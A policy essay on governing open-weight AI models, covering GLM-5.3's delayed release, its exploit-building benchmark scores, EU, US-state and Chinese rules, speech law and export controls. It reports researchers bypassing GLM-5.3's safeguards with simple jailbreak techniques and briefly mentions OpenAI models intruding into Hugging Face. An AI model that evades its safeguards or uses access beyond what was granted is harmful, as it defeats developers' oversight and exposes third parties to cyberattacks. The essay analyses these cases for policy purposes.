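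Some licences extend restrictions to derivatives. The Responsible AI Licences, a family that includes BLOOM's, list forbidden uses and require anyone who shares a modified copy to pass the list on. Companies that sell derivatives have good reason to comply, but people who remove a model's refusals and upload the result under a pseudonym do not.

Developers now use custom licences mainly to control commercial use of their models by other companies. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a reversal between American and Chinese developers. Google and Meta have adopted Apache 2.0, a standard licence with no list of banned uses, while the leading Chinese developers have become more restrictive. Moonshot requires a commercial agreement from anyone who runs Kimi K3 as a service or sells fine-tuning for it. MiniMax requires one for M3 above a revenue threshold and also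 prohibits certain uses.

An unusual clause in GLM-5.3's licence requires a company that sells access to the model or to fine-tuning to pass a "security review" by Z.ai if its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion over any twelve months. Z.ai decides the review's scope and method, within reason. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian IT firm noze, explains that the clause exempts companies that build the model into a specific product or merely pass requests to someone else's servers. For almost everyone else, the terms match those of the MIT licence, which allows nearly anything.

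As a safety measure, this clause applies to the wrong companies. It requires a review for Amazon and Microsoft, which already have large security teams and could be embarrassed by misuse, but not for a small host with no monitoring. The clause gives Z.ai some leverage over big American cloud companies, which may well be its purpose. Brand and Lambert also point out that the licence does not define "affiliates", so some companies cannot be sure whether the clause applies to them.

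### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. Wagner is not a neutral observer, because Concordia AI wrote a risk framework with Z.ai.

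Z.ai's reason was the model's skill at hacking. The company had built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". These are the scores it published, alongside those of Mythos 5 (Fable 5 without its cyber safeguards).

| Test | Skill | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
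| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | Finding flaws and confirming that they are real | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Developing attacks, with credit for partial progress | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, 2-hour budget | Attack tasks completed, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, 6-hour budget | Attack tasks completed, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Z.ai adjusted the hours on ExploitGym for the speed at which each model produces text, so that a model would not do worse merely because its servers were slow. noze adds that Z.ai does not list the American models among those it ran on this test, so their scores probably come from elsewhere.

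Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws during training, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so the jump was not entirely an accident. Z.ai did not intend such a large improvement at turning those flaws into attacks, but the two skills are close enough that it could have expected some of this. It could also have tested for exploit-building during training and changed the tasks, long before it had a finished model and a launch date.

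Z.ai argued that open-source software developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, not only the customers of a few closed-model companies. Alongside the model, it launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, and Open Source Shield, a programme that audits selected open-source projects.

### The two weeks before the weights

Z.ai said selected security partners would first evaluate the model "in controlled settings". It had already worked with researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). Together they had found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. Z.ai does not appear to have said whether the same groups had access to the model during the delay.

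Other people could probably use the model as well. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written while the weights were still private, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and an API price. Z.ai could still have kept its promise to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users by screening ordinary customers' requests.

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the download, so two weeks of work on screening, monitoring and verifying users would have had no effect on private copies.

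Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, although noze gives the date as 25 August. The later date seems more likely because *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* still describes the weights as forthcoming in the week that GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, came out, and IntuitionLabs dates that release to 26 August.

There seems to be no public record of what the two weeks changed. The model card gives detailed benchmark scores, down to the version of the software used for the tests, but no refusal rates, partner findings or comparison of the model before and after hardening. One user on Hugging Face complained, in *More refusals than 5.2*, that the new model refused more often than its predecessor. The hardening might have caused this, but the user thought Z.ai had copied the refusals from Claude's output, and Z.ai could have added them at any time.

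### GLM-5.3-Flash

Z.ai published Flash's weights under the plain MIT licence on the day it announced the model, while it was still holding back the weights of GLM-5.3. Flash has 321 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the larger model.

People had already used Flash for free under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who had made it. The trial gave Z.ai some experience of public use, but Brand and Lambert describe it as a way to build interest, and Z.ai does not seem to have presented it as a safety test.

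Flash turned out to be good at hacking too. According to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), Anthropic found that it could build a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices. An attacker who wanted such an attack did not need to wait for the larger model. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and GLM-5.3 94,403 times, by noze's count.

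Publishing a smaller model can be a good compromise, since most people cannot run the largest one. But the developer has to test the smaller model for the same dangerous capabilities. If Z.ai tested Flash this way, it has not published the results. Without them, delaying GLM-5.3 but not Flash looks inconsistent.

### What testers found afterwards

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the model's release. It ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cyber capability and estimated that the model was around four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

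Anthropic's comparison came on 29 September. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56, figures that Ariel Blanco repeats in *GLM-5.3* on the Donweb blog. These are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. If we treat the attempts as independent, the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.046

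or 4.6 percentage points, against a difference of 1.5. The test therefore does not show that either model is better. Repeated attempts at the same task are not really independent, so the true margin is somewhat different.

Anthropic's 12% and Z.ai's own 54.4% on the same benchmark measure different things. Z.ai averaged how far the model got through the stages of an attack, counting its best progress over three runs, while Anthropic counted only attempts that produced a working attack. By that stricter standard, the change since July is large. Kimi K3 had scored 32% for partial progress in the tests by CAISI and its British counterpart, but it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks.

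Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced in April. The newer Mythos 5 was well ahead of GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's own table. But other testers broadly agree about the jump. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10, though the tests were not identical.

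GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak and easy to bypass, whatever Z.ai did to the model's refusals in August. The model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards at least 64% of the time using simple techniques. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Le Fil IA reported that copies of GLM-5.3 without the safeguards were already circulating by the end of September.

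Blanco reports that, according to Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but the period was short, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, particularly if it ran on the attacker's own computers. Some victims also take months to notice a break-in.

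### What a short delay can achieve

A delay can protect people in two main ways. Defenders can fix flaws before attackers get the model, and testers can find problems that the developer then corrects or treats as a reason not to publish.

Two weeks is short for fixing flaws. Suppose that software makers fix half of the flaws a model can find every 60 days, which is an invented rate. In 14 days they would fix

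1 − 2^(−14/60) ≈ 15%

and in four months 75%. Many users would also need time to install the fixes. Anthropic gave its partners in Project Glasswing months with Mythos Preview before open models caught up, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai's delay was about a tenth of the four-to-seven-month lead that AISI had measured for the closed frontier over open models.

The delay was also short for outside testing. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 after its release. At the same speed, a tester who received GLM-5.3 on 14 August would have finished on 5 September, a week after the weights came out. Z.ai might not have wanted to give an unreleased model to an American government body, but a Chinese institute could have done the testing. A delay of five or six weeks would have left time for an outside assessment and a decision based on it.

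A two-week delay has few drawbacks and is long enough to find obvious faults, improve refusals somewhat and warn defenders of what is coming. It may be more valuable as a precedent, because Z.ai has publicly accepted that a model's hacking skill can be a reason to hold back its weights, and its customers did not leave in protest.

### What would have stopped the release

Z.ai did not say what test result would have made it withhold the weights. It announced the publication date at the start of the tests, when it already knew that the model had more than doubled its predecessor's scores at building attacks. Confirming this skill would therefore not have been enough to stop publication. Presumably the partners would have had to find something much worse, such as reliable attacks on well-defended networks, or a flaw in widely used software that nobody could fix in time. Under the framework Z.ai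 wrote with Concordia AI, a model in the red zone would have had to wait for a new evaluation, but Z.ai has not said which zone it put GLM-5.3 in.

Z.ai could not easily have argued that similar open models already existed. In its own comparison, Kimi K3 scored 22 points below GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and on ExploitGym Kimi K3 completed about a third as many tasks in the two-hour budget. OpenAI had justified releasing gpt-oss largely on the grounds that it added little to what other open models could do. By that standard, GLM-5.3's ability to build attacks would have counted against releasing it. Z.ai could have kept the full model on its own service for longer and let Open Source Shield use it there, which would have given defenders most of the benefit before attackers could get the weights. But a rival might then have published a comparable model first. The next strong candidate, Kimi K3.1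 Pro, came out about ten weeks later.

The decision was up to Z.ai's executives. Its security partners knew enough to object, and could have made a longer delay a condition of their help, but they had no veto. Hugging Face could have declined to host the files, but Z.ai could have published them elsewhere. The Chinese government was the only outsider that could have stopped the release, and draft export rules may give it a more direct way to stop future ones. American officials could assess the model only after its release, when all they could do was advise people how to defend themselves.

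## Laws that place duties on the developer

The European Union and three American states mainly require developers of advanced models to assess risks, publish documents and report serious incidents. Developers that meet these duties usually decide for themselves whether to release a model. No European or American law required Z.ai to get permission before it published GLM-5.3, for example.

Lawmakers needed a way to pick out advanced models before anyone could test them, and most chose training compute. The American states set their threshold at ten times the EU's. Many of the best open-weight models probably fall below the states' threshold, and some may fall just below the EU's.

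### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that trained it and put it on the European market. A research collaboration may have no obvious provider. Offering a model as a free download can count as putting it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather does not count, however much compute its training used.

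Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of its training data. It must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

Open-source developers do not have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint a representative if they publish the weights with information about the model's architecture and use. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary, because weights reveal little about the training data.

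The licence must also let anyone use, change and redistribute the model free of charge. The guidelines rule out licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses, or that add restrictions above a certain number of users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably fails this test, because it requires anyone who runs the model as a service to have a commercial agreement. The $10 billion revenue clause in GLM-5.3's licence is harder to judge. The guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses, but Z.ai's clause depends on the company's size. GLM-5.3-Flash has the plain MIT licence and should qualify.

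The exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", which in practice means one about as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the additional duties also apply to providers of open-source models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including with adversarial methods, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

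The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run starts. This may be the most useful rule in the Act for open weights, because it can give a regulator months to ask about data filtering and publication plans while the developer can still change both.

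A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The guidelines do not accept safeguards as a reason, which is sensible for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards. Because the most advanced models keep improving, an open model six months behind them might escape the extra duties even if it were more dangerous than any model that existed a year earlier.

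GLM-5.2 shows how much can depend on a single figure. With the 30 trillion training tokens assumed earlier, its training used about 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold. It would cross at

10²⁵ / (6 × 40 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹³ tokens

or about 42 trillion, which is not an outlandish number for a model of this size.

### Enforcement in Europe

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and have a model taken off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

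The 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not change the date when enforcement against providers of general-purpose models starts.

Providers can show compliance by following an approved code of practice. Those that don't must explain their own measures and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

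The office may not have enough staff to ask many questions. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit has to watch dozens of open-weight model families as well as closed models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI models' intrusion into Hugging Face from a company blog post. By October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

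An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The power is therefore much more effective if the AI Office uses it before publication, but a small team that learns of incidents from blog posts may struggle to act that early.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their definitions. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

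None of the three laws exempts open weights. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying, which covers putting the weights online. The New York and Illinois laws use almost the same words.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for the risk framework and audits |
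| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Annual outside audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with the model's release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most model cards already contain more than this. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, describe how much outside evaluators were involved, and publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them.

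The developer chooses the thresholds in its own framework, but it can be fined for breaking them. This turns a voluntary promise such as Meta's into a legal duty, at least for models above the compute threshold. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer with a vague framework is safer in court than one that has committed to an exact score on a biology test.

The transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. A developer can therefore publish the report at the same time as the open weights, too late to affect the decision to release them, as happened with Muse Spark Open.

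Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers do. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Under the Act, auditors will see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer has to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's own framework, so a reckless release could pass the audit if the framework allowed it.

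### What counts as catastrophic

The three state laws cover the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. They cover this risk only if it involves the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or acting "with no meaningful human oversight" in a cyberattack or serious crime.

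Because of the condition about oversight, a hacking incident might not count, however large the damage, if a criminal used an open model to write the exploit and then directed the attack personally. It would count if an autonomous agent did the same work. Yet much of the concern about GLM-5.3 is that it helps human attackers build working exploits.

The definition is stricter about dangerous information. A developer can disregard information that is publicly available in a similar form only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". The developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk just because another open-weight model would give the same answer.

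Incident reporting is difficult for developers of open-weight models because they cannot see private use. New York's governor addressed this when she signed the original bill in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her as writing that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. This is reasonable, but it means the state will first learn about many incidents from victims and journalists.

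### Open-weight models below the threshold

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models have crossed 10²⁶ operations. It cites projections that about 30 will have done so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also notes that the state laws cover foreign developers whose models are available to users in those states.

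Location may matter less than compute for now. By the usual formula, GLM-5.2 would have needed more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, and Muse Spark Open would have needed about as many. Unless later training added an enormous amount of compute, none of the three state laws would apply to either model.

A compute threshold is a good way to identify expensive models in advance, but regulators could hardly have used one to detect GLM-5.3's jump in hacking skill, because the jump came from later training alone.

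California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which is difficult when coverage depends on compute figures that developers keep secret.

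Critics in Europe complain that the threshold dates from 2023 and will soon cover too many ordinary models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite pressure from experts and governments. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but gave less priority to the other criteria for systemic risk.

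If the Commission simply raised the compute threshold to 10²⁶, it would exempt many open-weight models from the extra duties, including some near the frontier. A better amendment would keep compute as an early warning but rely more on tests for dangerous capabilities to decide what a developer must do before publishing a model.

### From the NTIA's advice to the federal review

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, concluded in its *Recommendations* that there was not enough evidence either to restrict the weights of advanced models or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider intervening if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. Possible interventions included licensing before release and allowing only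 hosted access.

The government has since become much better at collecting evidence. CAISI estimates how far open models trail closed ones, a gap the NTIA called the "policymaking runway". But the government does not seem to have published the thresholds or said what it would do if a model crossed them.

The NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights are made widely available. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the Trump administration had a voluntary review for new models, but that it apparently excluded open weights. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies against possible restrictions on Chinese models. Little about the review is public. He considers it voluntary in name only, because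 the government could threaten uncooperative companies with export controls.

The exclusion is partly defensible. The NTIA regarded closed models as a leading indicator of what open ones would later be able to do, so reviewing closed models gives some warning. But such reviews do not show how a particular open model behaves after fine-tuning, or whether its developer filtered the data well.

MacCarthy argues that publishing a model's weights should not excuse a company from safety testing. Critics reply that such testing is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. He answers that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This answer is rather weak, since a company can monitor fine-tuning on its own servers and stop it. A better answer is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves and test what remains, as OpenAI did with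 gpt-oss. Such a test is more useful when the model is easier to modify.

He also wants the government to ban open models that fail review, by acting against hosting platforms and cloud companies. The ban would keep most legitimate businesses from using failed models and make the largest of those models harder to run, but it would be more effective if the review came before the weights were public.

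### China's rules on services

China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must control what their models produce. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A developer that offers no such service is outside these rules.

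Uploading weights to an American website is probably not such a service, so the regulation does not seem to cover publishing weights. Z.ai and Moonshot must still comply for the services they run in China, which gives officials plenty of contact with them and leverage over them.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the Chinese government could certainly stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That is likely, although they may also have had no process for deciding.

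In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping supported both openness and "security and controllability", and Webster thinks Beijing has not settled the balance between them. He doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a ban, because the state already monitors the platforms they would have to use to organise. He considers a cyber threat to China itself a more plausible trigger. Open models bring China international goodwill and help companies that lack the chips to serve many users themselves. For now, Beijing's interests are a better guide than its regulations for foreign governments trying to predict whether it will allow a release.

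### Three invented developers

Suppose that three developers publish model weights that anyone in Europe or the United States can download.

- Alder is an American company with $40 billion in annual revenue. It trains its model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and also sells hosted access.
- Birch is an American start-up that has raised $3 billion but has only $200 million in revenue. It uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Cedar is a non-profit laboratory in Shanghai. It uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, publishes under the MIT licence and has no chatbot or API.

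The table assumes that it is 2028, so that all the Illinois duties apply, and that nobody has amended the laws.

| Duty | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU: notify the Commission, test the model and reduce systemic risks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its release counts as commercial |
| EU: technical documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| US states: basic transparency report and incident reports | Yes | Yes | No |
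| US states: published framework and summaries of risk assessments | Yes | No | No |
| New York and Illinois: registration | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois: annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| US federal review before release | Voluntary, and apparently closed to open weights | Voluntary, and apparently closed to open weights | Voluntary, and apparently closed to open weights |
| China: duties on public services | Only if it offers a service there | Only if it offers a service there | Probably none |

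Alder has the most duties, but the American penalties are tiny for a company that earns $1 million about every 13 minutes. In Europe, a penalty of 3% of its turnover would be $1.2 billion, a significant amount even for Alder.

Birch could publish a model trained with more compute than almost any other open model without telling the American public what its risk tests found, or whether it ran any. California requires it to report incidents and forbids it to mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. (Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can sue.) If Birch's revenue rose to $600 million in 2028, it would not become a large developer until January 2029, when anyone who wanted the model would already have it. The EU makes no such allowance for low revenue, and Birch could face a fine of up to €15 million.

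Cedar is closest to the case that worries people about open weights, and only the EU's rules have a clear chance of applying to it. The Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, but Cedar might argue that a non-profit laboratory with no customers has no such activity. The Commission would also find it hard to collect a fine from an organisation with no office or income in Europe, and would probably depend on Hugging Face to remove the page. If Cedar used six times as much compute, the basic American duties would apply too, but still without civil penalties.

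### The burden on small developers

Opponents of these laws often say that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance and small ones cannot. The American thresholds answer most of this. Take the chip used in an earlier example, which sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and suppose that it costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ / (2 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸ chip-hours

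or about $280 million. Newer chips could reduce the bill several times over, but a developer with that kind of budget can afford to write a short transparency report. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

The objection is stronger in Europe. At the same prices, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $28 million, and serious tests for biological and cyber risks could add noticeably to that. The general duties start at 10²³ FLOP, or about $280,000, which a university group could afford. Such a group can avoid the technical documentation requirement by publishing its model openly, but it still needs a copyright policy for a very large amount of text. Copyright has little to do with catastrophic risk, so the EU could lighten this duty for small developers without weakening its safety rules.

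Exempting developers with low revenue is harder to justify for open-weight models. With a hosted service, low revenue often means few users and so less opportunity for harm, but a free download can reach millions of people and earn nothing. An exemption should depend on whether the developer can afford to test its model, counting money raised from investors as well as revenue.

### Whether weights are speech

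The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts have sometimes extended it to computer code. If publishing weights is also speech, the government will find it difficult to make developers get permission before release, because American courts are especially hostile to such requirements, known as prior restraints.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues against protection on the grounds that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. People do not read weights to learn what a developer thinks. An article in the legal publication Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of human expression and have a strong claim to be "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires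 the government to show that a restriction is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

A separate argument is about models' outputs and how companies shape them. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper from the advocacy group TechFreedom, relies on the public's right to receive information and on developers' right to make editorial choices, such as selecting training data and designing guardrails. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot can give opinions that neither its user nor anyone at the company holds, so its answers are not well understood as communication between people. The article accepts that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

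The argument from editorial choice seems strongest against a law that tells developers which political views a model may express, and is much weaker against a rule about whether a model can guide someone through making a virus. But a judge might not draw that distinction clearly, and the outcome is uncertain. For example, in *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they also classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint.

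In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech. In 1965, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to justify any ban in court. A similar rule for AI might give an agency 60 days to test a model and then require it to convince a judge that the release should be blocked, with the dangerous details under seal. This would be a small burden for a government with good evidence. Without a deadline, an agency could block a release indefinitely by never finishing its tests.

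None of the three state laws requires a licence, so the dispute about weights mostly concerns laws America does not yet have. The more immediate question is whether a state can force companies to publish information about their models. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that laws requiring this may also conflict with the First Amendment, with California as an early test. If a court struck down disclosure duties, most of what SB 53 requires before a release would be gone, even if the court never considered the status of weights.

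### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal liability if the company meets certain conditions. One bill in the Illinois General Assembly would protect developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Among other conditions, the developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol.

This would give developers of open-weight models some certainty, since a court might otherwise hold them responsible for the actions of strangers for years after a release. But publishing a protocol is very little to require in exchange for such broad protection. A developer that carelessly skipped fine-tuning tests might keep its immunity as long as it had not been reckless. If legislators want a safe harbour, they should at least make it depend on worst-case testing by someone outside the company, with the results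 available to the regulator before publication.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that American AI companies that claim protection from antitrust law should, in return, have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Users would get an alternative to Chinese models, and companies would no longer decide on each release according to their commercial interests at the time.

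The schedule is also the proposal's weak point, because a legal promise would create even more pressure to pass a model on time than the release dates Z.ai and Moonshot announced voluntarily. The proposal could work if a failed evaluation automatically suspended the deadline without penalty to the company, and if the evaluators had no stake in the release. The companies could also meet their obligations with older models, whose risks researchers would have had longer to study.

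## Export controls on model weights

Most laws on AI developers let the company decide whether to publish its model weights. Under export law, a government can take that decision away by forbidding the company to send them abroad without a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules on which goods, software and technical information need an export licence. This system suits model weights reasonably well while a single company holds them, because BIS can name the file, tell the company not to send it abroad, and punish the company if it does.

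US export rules mostly exempt published information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites § 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts widely disseminated software and reflects First Amendment values of free access to information. According to the article, Anthropic could plausibly have invoked this exemption for its hosted model Fable 5. That seems factually doubtful to me, because the public could use Fable but never had the software.

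There is also a practical reason for the exemption. A licence requirement depends on exporters applying for a licence, but after a public upload, a user in Minsk can get the weights from any of thousands of strangers who will not apply to BIS for one. A government could repeal the exemption, but it could not enforce the new rule against most of the people breaking it. An export control on open weights therefore has to work before the first upload.

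### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added model weights to the American export control list for the first time. Exporting a closed model's weights to any country would require a licence if training had used more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* quotes the rule's aim that the most advanced American weights be stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions".

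The rule excluded models with public weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left most open-source development outside the controls. The compute threshold would have excluded many of these models anyway, probably including GLM-5.2.

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies a worse problem. The rule also covered advanced models that foreign developers trained on US-controlled hardware, unless they published the weights. CSIS calls open-sourcing an "escape hatch" for countries that wanted to avoid American control. The rule would have rewarded developers for publishing their weights, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse.

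Nobody found out how strong this incentive was, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. That left no category for model weights on the control list.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. It switched them off for everyone in order to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It explained on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

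*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. BIS used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

The control worked within hours, but its legal basis was much weaker. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable customer sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights. The Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as one.

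The government could reply that foreign rivals can distil a hosted model by training their own model on its answers. However, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with enough work. Distillation also takes work, so it is hard to see why enabling it should count as a release when sharing object code does not.

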